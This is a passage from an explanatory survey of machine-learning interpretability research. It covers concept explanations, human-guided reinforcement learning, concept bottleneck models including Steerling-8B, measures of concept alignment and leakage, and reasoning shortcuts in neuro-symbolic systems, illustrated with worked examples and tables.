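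Other students played the Sokoban puzzle themselves, in a version where pushing the box before turning on the switch ended the attempt. After such a mistake, 23 of them saw an explanation in concepts, and 25 saw a saliency map whose highlighted area included the switch. Students who saw the concept explanation averaged 44 seconds to solve the puzzle, and those who saw the map averaged 134 seconds. The researchers discarded 12 other responses because those participants didn't confirm that they had looked at the explanation.

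The experiment shows that naming a precondition teaches people the rules of a game faster than highlighting part of the screen, but it doesn't test whether they can predict what the machine will do. The explanations describe the machine's model of the task, and Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the machine reasons soundly from that model. If a network jumped over the skull only because it had often jumped in training, the skull would still be a good reason not to walk left, but it would have played no part in the network's decision.

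Their system also assumes that the user knows nothing about the machine's model, so it can't leave out facts the user already knows, though a person explaining the same decision would.

### Turning named objects into training

To take advice, a system has to turn the user's words into changes in the network's weights. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces a system for this called EXPAND. It trains networks by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. A human trainer watches recordings of the network's play, marks actions as good or bad, and selects the objects that mattered. When teaching a car to brake, for example, the trainer could select the stop sign.

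The network works on pixels and has no unit for "stop sign". An ordinary object detector therefore finds the object and draws a box around it, and a tracker follows it from frame to frame. EXPAND then makes several copies of the frame with everything outside the boxes blurred. Training penalises the network when it values an action differently in the blurred and original frames. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that the network predicts for taking action *a* in frame *s*, and *s*′ is a blurred copy, the penalty is the average of

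|*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*′, *a*)|

over all the copies and actions. If the network values braking at 5 in the original frame and at 3 when the trees are blurred, the difference is 2. Training reduces it by making the trees matter less. A separate penalty applies when the network ranks another action above one marked good, or ranks an action marked bad above all the others.

The main tests used a simulated trainer, in which already trained networks judged the actions and handwritten code selected the objects. In a simple taxi game and in Pong, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with 35% less experience and feedback than methods that used only good and bad marks. In the driving game Enduro, it needed about 80,000 samples to reach a score that took a rival method 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, selecting objects brought no improvement over the marks alone. Blurring whole frames didn't help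 in any of the games and sometimes made learning worse, so the benefit came from knowing which objects mattered.

Guan and colleagues also ran a small trial of EXPAND with human trainers on Enduro, with three runs of each method and at most 30 minutes of human time per run. Trainers who gave only marks provided 2,405 on average. Those who also selected objects provided 2,026, about 16% fewer, and EXPAND still learned substantially better. Enduro suits the method because the detector could highlight all the cars and lanes automatically, so the trainer only had to deselect the irrelevant ones.

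Advice given through EXPAND changes the network that acts, a requirement that a fluent reply from a language model can fail to meet. But the vocabulary is very limited. A trainer can convey that the stop sign matters, but not that the car should stop only if the sign faces it. Kambhampati and colleagues call this kind of advice "quasi-symbolic". They also describe a system that uses named goals and waypoints to work out which parts of a person's demonstration are important, so the person doesn't have to select anything.

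### Concept bottlenecks in 2025 and 2026

The concept bottlenecks of 2020 classified images and needed concept labels for all their training data. Some newer methods start from a network that is already trained. One of them, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as earlier work, turns one layer of the network into a bottleneck using only a small set of labelled examples. Other newer methods generate things instead of classifying them. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) applies bottlenecks to molecule design, where a user changes a concept's value to change the molecule that the model generates.

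Researchers have also added bottlenecks to sparse autoencoders, which split another network's activity into many separate features. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues found that these features often lacked the concepts users wanted (*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). They removed features of little use and added a small bottleneck for concepts chosen by the user. This improved interpretability by 32% and control by 14.5% on measures they had devised themselves.

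The largest test of the built-in approach is Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Its bottleneck has more than 33,000 named concepts. Because people could not have labelled more than a trillion tokens by hand, Guide Labs built a program that extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into concepts, and labelled the tokens. The concept names are therefore reliable only if the program's labels are accurate.

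The bottleneck in Steerling-8B is not strict, because no list of concepts covers everything in ordinary text. The model uses named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder that belongs to no concept, and it calculates a score for each possible word by adding up their contributions. For the word "fever", named concepts such as "infection" might contribute 2.5, unnamed ones 1.0 and the remainder 0.5, for a total of 4.0. The sum is exact, so a user can tell how much each named concept contributed and how much came from the unnamed concepts and the remainder. But the sum covers only the last step and doesn't explain how the many layers before the bottleneck produced a high value for "infection".

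Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their experiments, adding concepts lowered performance by a small and roughly constant amount as models grew, and larger models made more of their predictions through the concepts. If other groups confirm this, it would undermine the common assumption that readable models must fall further behind as they grow. So far, the results come only from the developer, using its own measures of interpretability.

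Basu and colleagues used their descriptions of patients to test whether changing the concepts in Steerling-8B could correct its mistakes. The model flagged 51 of the 144 dangerous cases. For each type of danger, they identified the 20 concepts whose values differed most between the cases the model had caught and those it had missed. They then changed these concepts in 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor. The model had originally caught 47 of these and missed 85.

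| Change to the concepts | Missed cases corrected, out of 85 | Caught cases lost, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the 20 related concepts to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Set them to high values typical of caught cases | 19 | 24 |
| Set random concepts to zero | 26 | 29 |

Changing the related concepts worked no better than changing random ones, and both did more harm than good. This doesn't contradict the exact sum, because a concept can contribute a known amount to each word and still be the wrong one to change. The test is limited because a statistical procedure chose the concepts, whereas a doctor would choose them by name. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, and they may be too general for decisions about urgent care. The test also appeared five months before Guide Labs' paper, so the model may have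 changed since.

Users who change a concept also need to know which values to enter, because the units in many bottlenecks don't simply hold 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". In their bird models, Koh and colleagues entered a low or high value from the training data, at the 5th or 95th percentile, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still describes this as the usual practice. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports that in models that generate text, a simple way of setting the values can fail without warning when a user asks for a combination of attributes that was absent from the training data. Earlier language models with bottlenecks had been tested on only one attribute at a time, which could not have revealed this failure.

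## When can a learned unit carry a human name?

In a strict concept bottleneck, the answer depends on the value called "bone spurs", but the name doesn't guarantee that the value tracks bone spurs. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) ask when people can safely name a unit after one of their own concepts. They call the required match between unit and concept "alignment", though "concept alignment" is clearer because "AI alignment" usually refers to the goals of AI systems. Their paper consists of definitions and proofs, so the experimental evidence comes from other work, including one of their earlier papers.

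### Two observers and a set of knobs

The account starts with a machine and a particular person observing the same image. Properties of the world, such as an object's size and colour, determine the image. The machine turns the image into values of its units, and the person turns it into their own concepts, which they have names for.

A person's concepts can differ from the properties that produced the image. A colour-blind person can't distinguish some wavelengths of light that affect the image. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them and just notice that the apple is red. Most people would still have no name for a unit that tracked one of those processes perfectly.

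To find out which units deserve which names, the person plays what Marconato and colleagues call a name transfer game. The person has a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the machine's units. For the concept of size, the game goes as follows:

1. The person turns the size knob, so the object in the image grows and nothing else changes.
2. They watch which units on the display move.
3. They turn the other knobs and check that the unit they have picked out stays still.
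4. If they can tell from the movements that the unit encodes size, they call it "size".

The knobs are important because properties often occur together in data. Suppose most of the large objects in a collection of images are red. A unit that responds only to red will have higher values for large objects on average, and someone who compared averages might call it "size". Turning the size knob exposes the mistake, because the object's size changes while its colour and the unit's value stay the same.

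Researchers can run this test on computer-generated images because a program can change one property at a time. Nobody can narrow the joint in a patient's X-ray and leave everything else unchanged. For real images, engineers usually collect labelled examples and look for units that match the labels, so they can still mistake one property for another that often occurs with it.

### Two conditions for a name

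Marconato and colleagues require a unit to meet two conditions, which they label D1 and D2:

- **D1:** The unit depends on only one human concept. As long as that concept stays fixed, changes to the others make no difference to the unit.
- **D2:** The unit's average value rises every time the concept increases, or falls every time it increases.

In symbols, D1 requires that the unit *M*ⱼ is a function of a single human concept *H*ᵢ and some random noise *N*ⱼ:

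*M*ⱼ = *μ*ⱼ(*H*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ).

D2 requires that for every pair of values *h* < *h*′,

E[*μ*ⱼ(*h*, *N*ⱼ)] < E[*μ*ⱼ(*h*′, *N*ⱼ)],

or that the opposite inequality holds for every pair. E stands for the average over the noise, so the unit may vary a little between images of objects of the same size.

Suppose objects come in sizes 1, 2 and 3 and are either blue or red. The table shows the average outputs of three possible units.

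| Unit | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Depends on one concept (D1) | Consistent direction (D2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 | Yes | No |
| C | 10 if blue, 20 if red | 20 if blue, 30 if red | 30 if blue, 40 if red | No | Yes, for either colour |

Unit A can carry the name "size". So could a unit with outputs of 30, 20 and 10, because a person can easily learn that a lower output means a larger object. Unit C can't, because an output of 20 could come from a small red object or a medium blue one.

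Unit B contains all the information about size and none about colour, but its outputs are in the wrong order. A user who sees the output rise from 20 to 30 as an object grows will expect an output of 10 to mean a small object, when it means the largest. The user could memorise the code for three sizes, but not for a continuous scale that a network had cut into hundreds of pieces and shuffled.

A disentangled representation, in which each unit responds to only one underlying factor, is not necessarily readable, though researchers have often hoped it would be. A person also has to understand how each unit's values relate to its factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to D1, so unit B is disentangled but still unfit for its name.

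A machine may have several units for one concept. If one unit gives the temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, both meet the conditions and can be called "temperature".

### Measuring disentanglement and concept alignment

Raphael Suter and colleagues proposed a way to measure disentanglement in 2019. Researchers fix one concept, vary the others, and record the largest change in the unit's average output. They then average this change over the values of the fixed concept. For unit C, suppose blue and red are equally common. At size 2, its average output is 25. Making the object red changes the output to 30, and making it blue changes it to 20, so the largest change is 5. The other sizes give the same result. Units A and B both score zero, as a disentangled unit should, so the measure can't detect what is wrong with unit B.

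Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, used a different measure, called linear DCI, that takes some account of D2. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the human concepts from the machine's units, then examined the size of the weights. A unit that helps to predict only one concept gets a perfect score. If unit *j* has a share *b*ⱼᵢ of its weight on concept *i*, and there are *n* concepts, the spread of its weights is

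*H*ⱼ = −Σᵢ *b*ⱼᵢ log*ₙ* *b*ⱼᵢ.

The alignment score is 1 minus the average spread of the units, where units that matter more to the predictions count more. Suppose there are two concepts, size and colour, and two equally important units. One unit has all its weight on size, so its spread is 0. The other has 90% of its weight on colour and 10% on size, so its spread is 0.47. The score is 1 − 0.47/2, or about 0.77.

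Researchers also need to check how well the formula predicts. For unit B, the best straight line turns outputs of 20, 30 and 10 into predicted sizes of 2, 1.5 and 2.5, when the true sizes are 1, 2 and 3. Here the poor fit correctly signals a problem, but a straight line also fits badly if the outputs are 10, 11 and 1,000, which meet both conditions. Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the two conditions separately, with a test like Suter's for D1 and a rank correlation for D2. A rank correlation compares only the order of values, so a curved relationship doesn't lower the score if the order is preserved.

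A GlanceNet is a concept bottleneck that also learns to reconstruct the image from its units and checks for unfamiliar inputs. Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary bottlenecks on three image collections, varying the share of images with concept labels. GlanceNets had better alignment scores in 13 of 15 comparisons. On celebrity photographs with full concept labels, the difference was almost 8%, yet the two kinds of model predicted the labels almost equally well. Comparing only their accuracy on concept labels would not have shown which had cleaner units.

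### Predicting position from shape and size

Marconato and colleagues tested for concept leakage, or hidden information in a concept's value, using dSprites, a collection of simple images that each show one white shape on a black background. The images vary in shape, size, rotation and position. The test had four steps:

1. Train a concept extractor on images in which shape, size and rotation vary but the position stays almost constant near the centre. Provide labels for all three varying concepts.
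2. Freeze the extractor and give it images with the shape in other positions.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict which part of the image the shape is in, using only the extractor's values for shape, size and rotation.
4. Test the classifier on new images.

The true shape, size and rotation don't reveal an object's position, so the classifier should be right about half the time. Marconato and colleagues define the leakage as

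2 × |accuracy − ½|,

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The leakage was 80% for an ordinary concept bottleneck, equivalent to an accuracy of 90%. For a GlanceNet without its check for unfamiliar inputs, it was 98%, equivalent to an accuracy of 99%.

With the check, the GlanceNet rejected almost all the images with moved shapes, and the leakage became negligible. But the test counted each rejection as a random guess, so this result doesn't show that the units had stopped carrying information about position. Plots of the units still showed the two positions clearly separated. The check usefully warns users that the names no longer apply, but it doesn't change the units.

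Position hardly changed during training, so the extractor wasn't trained to ignore it. A person playing the name transfer game with centred shapes could correctly call a unit "size", then find that it responds to position when the shapes move. Marconato and colleagues prove that concept alignment rules out leakage, but only for inputs where the alignment holds. A name that fits a unit on the training images therefore may not fit it on other images.

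The 2023 paper also gives a general definition of leakage. It compares the best predictor that uses the concept values with the best one that doesn't, for a label the concepts should not help to predict. Each predictor's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If Λ is the difference between the two scores, *M* the concept values, *Y* the label and *G* the properties that really determine it, then

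*I*(*M*, *Y*) ≤ Λ ≤ *I*(*G*, *Y*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A label that is yes half the time and no half the time has one bit of uncertainty. If a classifier predicts that label from the concept values with 90% accuracy, the values contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the label.

The dSprites test shows that another program can extract the position but, as with brain recordings, doesn't prove that the original network uses it. When engineers train the whole network together, however, the later layers can learn to use any information the concept values contain.

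### How the extra information gets in

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even in a network whose concept extractor was not trained on the final task. The extractor learned two concepts for handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers froze it and trained a second network to decide from these two values whether a digit was odd or even. This task included no fours or fives, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and a predictor given the correct values could only guess. The second network was right 69% of the time.

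It could do this because the extractor's values are graded. An image of a 9 might get 0.1 for "is a 4" and an image of a 0 might get 0.001. Both mean "no", but the gap between them gives some information about how the digit looks. In the experiment, the value for "is a 4" correlated with the main way the images differed from each other, and that difference alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

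Leakage can be worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues created an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They gave one network labels for only two of the concepts. The true values of these two determine the answer only when they agree, so a predictor that uses them has to guess the rest of the time. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, is 0.875. The network achieved 0.999 because its values for the two labelled concepts also encoded information about the third.

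*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example of this problem. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors read from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. The model could learn to encode signs of spread in the value labelled "tumour grade". A doctor who corrected that value would then also erase the information about spread, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

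The obvious remedies have limits. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit that could learn the missing concept, but it didn't do so reliably, and the named units still leaked. They also tried a method that removes correlations between concepts, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. If *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated, although *x* determines *x*².

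Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 helps more. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. A model with graded values was still highly accurate, but rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Parisini and colleagues say a bottleneck has no leakage by definition if its parts are trained separately and its values are rounded. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image.

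These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Parisini and colleagues count only information beyond the true concept values, while Mahinpei and colleagues also worry about concepts whose true values are informative for no sensible reason. Rounding also can't correct a unit that is systematically wrong. If an extractor calls every square in one corner a heart, its rounded values still depend on position.

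Researchers also disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame the use of graded values for yes-or-no concepts, while Marconato and colleagues blame the mixing of concepts. They discuss a model that tries to tell cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail", which are true of both animals. If the two units responded only to fur and tails, they could not separate cats from dogs, whether or not their values were graded. The explanations are compatible, since mixing adds extra information to a unit and graded values give the unit room to hold it.

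### Why accurate concept labels are not enough

Engineers usually evaluate a concept by comparing its rounded value with a person's label. Suppose a unit called "young" has the value 0.9 for young people in basketball shirts and 0.6 for other young people. Both values round to "yes", so the unit is perfectly accurate by this measure, but later layers can use the difference to detect basketball shirts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps predict that a person is male.

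Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that had nearly the same accuracy but different amounts of leakage. They gave each model the true concept values and measured how much less accurate its answers were than those of a final layer trained on true values from the start. In one pair, both models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, but the gap in answer accuracy was zero for one and 67 percentage points for the other, whose training had given less weight to the concept labels. Concept accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two models, though the second was nearly useless to anyone who wanted to correct it.

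A large loss after corrections is strong evidence of leakage. A small loss doesn't rule it out, especially in models that use a vector instead of a single number for each concept. Parisini and colleagues therefore devised two scores that measure the hidden information more directly. Concepts-task leakage compares how much a predicted concept and its true value reveal about the answer. If *ĉ*ᵢ is the predicted value of concept *i*, *c*ᵢ the true value and *y* the answer, the score is

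CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ, *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the true tumour grade removes 20% of the uncertainty about the treatment and the model's value for the grade removes 50%. The leakage score is then 0.3. Subtracting the information in the true value is necessary because a concept is supposed to help predict the answer. The other score, interconcept leakage, makes the same kind of comparison for what two concepts reveal about each other.

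Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the loss after corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for photographs of skin lesions, where the leakage score explained about a quarter of the variation between models. An older measure did worse on most datasets and gave high scores even to models with no leakage. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and too much weight made the models worse at the task.

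Other recent measures use different baselines. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts as leakage any accuracy above the best that could be achieved with the true concepts. In Mahinpei's task with the missing concept, that best accuracy is 75%, so a model that was right 95% of the time would have a leakage of 0.20. This method needs no access to the network's internal values, but it would miss leakage in a model that was inaccurate for other reasons. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) use a classifier to estimate the hidden information and report that the choice of classifier affects how stable the results are. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data. None of these measures yet has a threshold that a hospital could use to decide how much leakage is too much.

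### Whose concepts, and how precise?

Concept alignment is a relation between a machine and a particular person, so a unit can be readable for one user and unreadable for another. Marconato and colleagues note that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. Training on labels from crowd workers or an online collection doesn't solve this, because those labels reflect what the labelers meant. They make the same criticism of their own GlanceNets, which match the properties that generated an image rather than any user's concepts. They suggest training on general labels first, then adjusting the model with a few labels from its intended user.

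People's concepts also affect each other. For example, heating a piece of metal can change its colour. Concept alignment is still possible if changing the machine's temperature unit changes its colour unit in the same way. But if the machine has no link between the two, a user who changes the temperature unit will expect the colour unit to change as well, and it will stay the same even though both units have accurate names.

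Some human concepts, such as shape, have no natural order (a square is neither more nor less than a heart), so D2 can't apply to them directly. Marconato and colleagues therefore allow names for groups of units. Three units could together encode shape, or two could encode an object's position as a distance and an angle. The units in a group may mix with each other but not with units outside it. D2 then requires that a person can work out the concept from the group and anticipate how the group will change. Position works as a group, but combining nose shape and sky colour would be confusing. What people find easy to anticipate can't be derived mathematically, so they leave that to user studies.

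Even for ordered concepts, D2 can be too strict. A unit that outputs 0 for sizes 1 and 2 and 1 for size 3 fails as a unit for "size" because its output doesn't rise between the first two. It would pass as a unit for "large" if the person also counts only size 3 as large. D2 can also be too weak. Outputs of 10, 11 and 1,000 for the three sizes rise consistently, but someone who assumes that 500 means a medium-sized object will be wrong. Marconato and colleagues allow engineers to set stricter requirements for particular uses. A doctor adjusting a dose may need equal steps in the unit's output to mean equal steps in the dose, while someone sorting apples by ripeness may need only the order.

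Vague concepts are harder to fit into the definition, which gives each human concept a definite value for every image. People disagree about whether a 38-year-old is young, and the same person might give different answers on different days. The paper argues that approximate alignment is enough, since people communicate successfully without agreeing exactly on what words mean. The match may also need to hold only for values that appear in explanations. If a program that sorts apples uses "red" in its explanations but never "blue", only "red" has to match what users mean by the word.

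This makes the definition more practical, but engineers still have to decide which disagreements are harmless. The name "young" may be good enough for a unit whose output differs from its user's judgment only for people in their late thirties, but not for one whose output differs whenever someone wears a basketball shirt, even if the number of disagreements is the same.

### Readable but unfaithful

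A concept can match the user's meaning perfectly and still have no effect on the machine's answer. Marconato and colleagues therefore distinguish concept alignment, which is whether the concept matches what a person means by its name, from faithfulness, which is whether the machine uses the concept to compute its answer. Basu and colleagues' classifier identified dangerous medical cases, as its name implied, but the language model's replies often didn't match its classifications.

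Leakage scores have the same blind spot. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for four kinds of concept bottleneck.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Bottleneck with a vector for each concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

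The energy-based model looks by far the cleanest, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so training doesn't push it to encode extra information in them. Correcting one of its concepts might therefore leave the answer unchanged. The scores come from one training run per model, so the differences among the other three are less certain.

Aligned units make it easier to produce faithful explanations. Suppose engineers want to translate a network's units into a person's yes-or-no concepts without losing information. If the units mix the concepts in a complicated way, Marconato and colleagues estimate that the engineers may need up to 2ˡ labelled examples for *l* concepts, which is more than a million for 20 concepts. If each unit already matches one concept, they only need to vary each unit once, which takes about 20 examples.

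Many designs also let information reach the network's output without passing through the named concepts, for example through the unnamed remainder in Steerling-8B. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts these routes as another source of leakage and notes that removing them can make a model substantially less accurate.

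## Do the concepts in neuro-symbolic systems mean what their names say?

Koh and colleagues trained their concept bottlenecks on labels for every concept, but the self-driving car in the running example learns only from correct actions. It can therefore drive perfectly and still attach the names "red light" and "pedestrian" to the wrong things. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts but still produces correct final answers.

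Reasoning shortcuts can occur without leakage. A value called "red light" can be strictly yes or no, with no hidden information, and still stand for pedestrians.

### Counting the mappings that drive correctly

Suppose the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian and may go otherwise. If we leave out the green light, there are four kinds of scene, and the extractor can output any of four combinations of concepts for each. If it always gives the same output for the same kind of scene, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings from scenes to outputs. The table shows which outputs lead to the correct action.

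| True scene | Correct action | Outputs that give this action | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |

The output for one kind of scene doesn't restrict the output for another, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings get every action right. Engineers intended one of these, and the other 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut outputs "red light" for everything that should make the car stop, and another swaps the two names.

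The number of mappings that give correct answers grows very quickly. Marconato and colleagues explain in their 2026 overview that each answer compatible with *M* combinations of concepts multiplies this number by *M*ᴹ. With the green light included, two combinations lead to "go" and six to "stop", so 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 mappings produce correct driving decisions.

The number of possible mappings falls sharply if the extractor computes each concept only from its own factor, so that the value called "red light" can depend only on red lights. On an empty road, both values must be "no", or the car would stop unnecessarily. The pedestrian value must therefore be "no" whenever there is no pedestrian. In a scene with only a red light, only the red light value can then make the car stop, so it must be "yes". The same argument applies to pedestrians, so only the intended mapping remains possible.

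This depends on each value using its *own* factor. If each could use either factor, but only one, the swapped names would also be possible. Both units would then meet the two conditions for a readable unit, and a person who tested them could name them correctly, but the names the rule's author assigned in advance would be the wrong way round. The restriction also doesn't determine the value for the green light, which has no effect on the action, so that value could be right, reversed, always "yes" or always "no".

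Engineers can't easily impose this restriction on dashcam images because they would have to separate the part showing the traffic light from the parts showing pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues point out that hand-drawn boxes around objects are seldom available and that automatic detectors introduce their own errors.

### When the rule changes

Engineers often want to reuse an extractor under a different rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows what happens if the ambulance uses the extractor that outputs "red light" for every reason to stop.

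| True scene | Extractor's output | Action under the ordinary rule | Correct action in an emergency | Actual action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop | **Go** |

The ambulance drives at pedestrians, although the rule is correct and the extractor never caused a wrong action before. Of the 26 shortcuts, 15 would make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Another 8 would only make it wait at red lights it could pass, and the remaining 3 would not affect its actions.

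Under the original rule, the shortcut also makes explanations wrong. When the car stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. Formal verification has a similar weakness. An engineer might use software to prove that the car always stops when the value called "pedestrian" is "yes", but the proof could be valid without showing that the car stops for real pedestrians.

However, a shortcut does no harm to someone who only wants the right action and never changes the rule, so Marconato and colleagues don't consider affected systems unusable. The concepts need to be right when people rely on them for explanations, corrections or new tasks.

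### Why correct answers do not identify the concepts

In general, the concept extractor *f* takes an input *x* with true concepts *g* and gives each combination of concepts *c* a probability. The inference layer *β* turns these into an answer *y* using the prior knowledge *K*, the set of rules that engineers supply. In a probabilistic system, the probability of an answer is

*p*(*y* | *x*; *K*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*), over all *c* consistent with *y* under *K*.

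Training raises the probability of the correct answer. Consider an image with a pedestrian and no red light. One extractor gives "pedestrian only" a probability of 1, another gives "red light only" a probability of 1, and a third gives each a probability of 0.5. In all three cases the probability of "stop" is 1, the maximum, so training does not favor the correct extractor. Adding a million similar images doesn't help, because all three extractors lead to the correct answer on those too.

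To count the possible errors, let *α* be a mapping from true combinations of concepts to the extractor's outputs. It preserves the answers if

*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of deterministic shortcuts is the number of learnable mappings that meet this condition, minus one for the intended mapping. This number is the same for all the common types of neuro-symbolic system. Systems based on probabilistic logic handle uncertain concepts differently from those based on fuzzy logic, but both derive the same answers from definite concepts.

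If the count is zero, a system that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts. The proof assumes that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that mixing two combinations with different answers makes the inference layer less confident. Probabilistic systems meet the last condition, but some fuzzy ones may not.

### Four causes of shortcuts

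The number of shortcuts depends on the knowledge, the training data, the loss and the family of mappings that the extractor can learn.

Knowledge leaves more room for error when several combinations of concepts give the same answer. Suppose there are two yes-or-no concepts, *C*₁ and *C*₂, each written as 0 or 1. If the answer is 2*C*₁ + *C*₂, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each answer comes from only one combination. If the answer is "*C*₁ or *C*₂", three of the four combinations give the same answer, as in the driving example.

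A network can also satisfy a rule without applying it. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, describe a digit reader that gets no labelled sixes. Instead, it gets the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the original is a 6. A network that never outputs "9" for a rotated image fully satisfies this rule but learns nothing about sixes.

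Each new combination in the training data adds a condition that the mapping must meet. Suppose a system learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Marconato and colleagues show that adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every such error. The first new sum forces the system to read 5 correctly, which determines 4 and 3, and 3 then determines 2. But more data can't always remove every shortcut. In the driving example, 26 remain even when the training images cover all four kinds of scene, compared with 35 when no image shows a red light and a pedestrian together.

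With the same two sums, a system could read both 2 and 5 as 4 if it also read 3 as 1 and 4 as 5. Engineers could add a penalty to the loss, the formula that training minimises, for failing to redraw the original images from the concept values. The system would then do badly, because the value 4 could stand for an image of either a 2 or a 5.

Which mappings a network can learn depends on its design. If the same network reads each digit separately, its reading of one digit can't depend on the other. For ordinary addition with every pair of digits in the training data, this design rules out all shortcuts, since the sum of two identical digits is twice that digit. It doesn't rule them all out when the task is only to say whether two binary digits differ, because a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets all the answers right.

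### What happens in trained systems

A system won't necessarily learn a mapping just because it is possible, so researchers also train systems and compare the concepts they learn with the true ones. The benchmark suite rsbench, published in 2024, provides tasks for this. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the system must add two handwritten digits. The digits are both even or both odd in the training data, but the test data pairs an even digit with an odd one. In Kand-Logic, the system must classify scenes of coloured shapes by a logical pattern. BDD-OIA uses real dashcam images, with rules that connect 20 yes-or-no concepts to four driving actions.

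Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested whether a single labelled example per concept could prevent shortcuts. Their network turns each image into a vector and averages the vectors of a concept's labelled examples into a "prototype". If *d*(*c*) is the distance from a new image to the prototype of concept *c*, the probability of *c* is

*p*(*c* | *x*) = e^−*d*(*c*)² / Σ e^−*d*(*c*′)²,

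where the sum covers all the competing concepts *c*′. Suppose a digit's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9, and all the others are far away. The probability of a 4 is then about 88%. Training still rewards correct final answers, but a reading that satisfies the rule now also has to fit what the labelled digits look like.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared this method with the standard version of DeepProbLog, a probabilistic neuro-symbolic system. They measured concept quality by the average F1 score across concepts, which penalises both false detections and missed cases. The average rose from 4% with standard DeepProbLog to 96% with this method on MNIST-EvenOdd, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the standard system did worse than guessing on MNIST-EvenOdd and must have learned to misread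 digits consistently.

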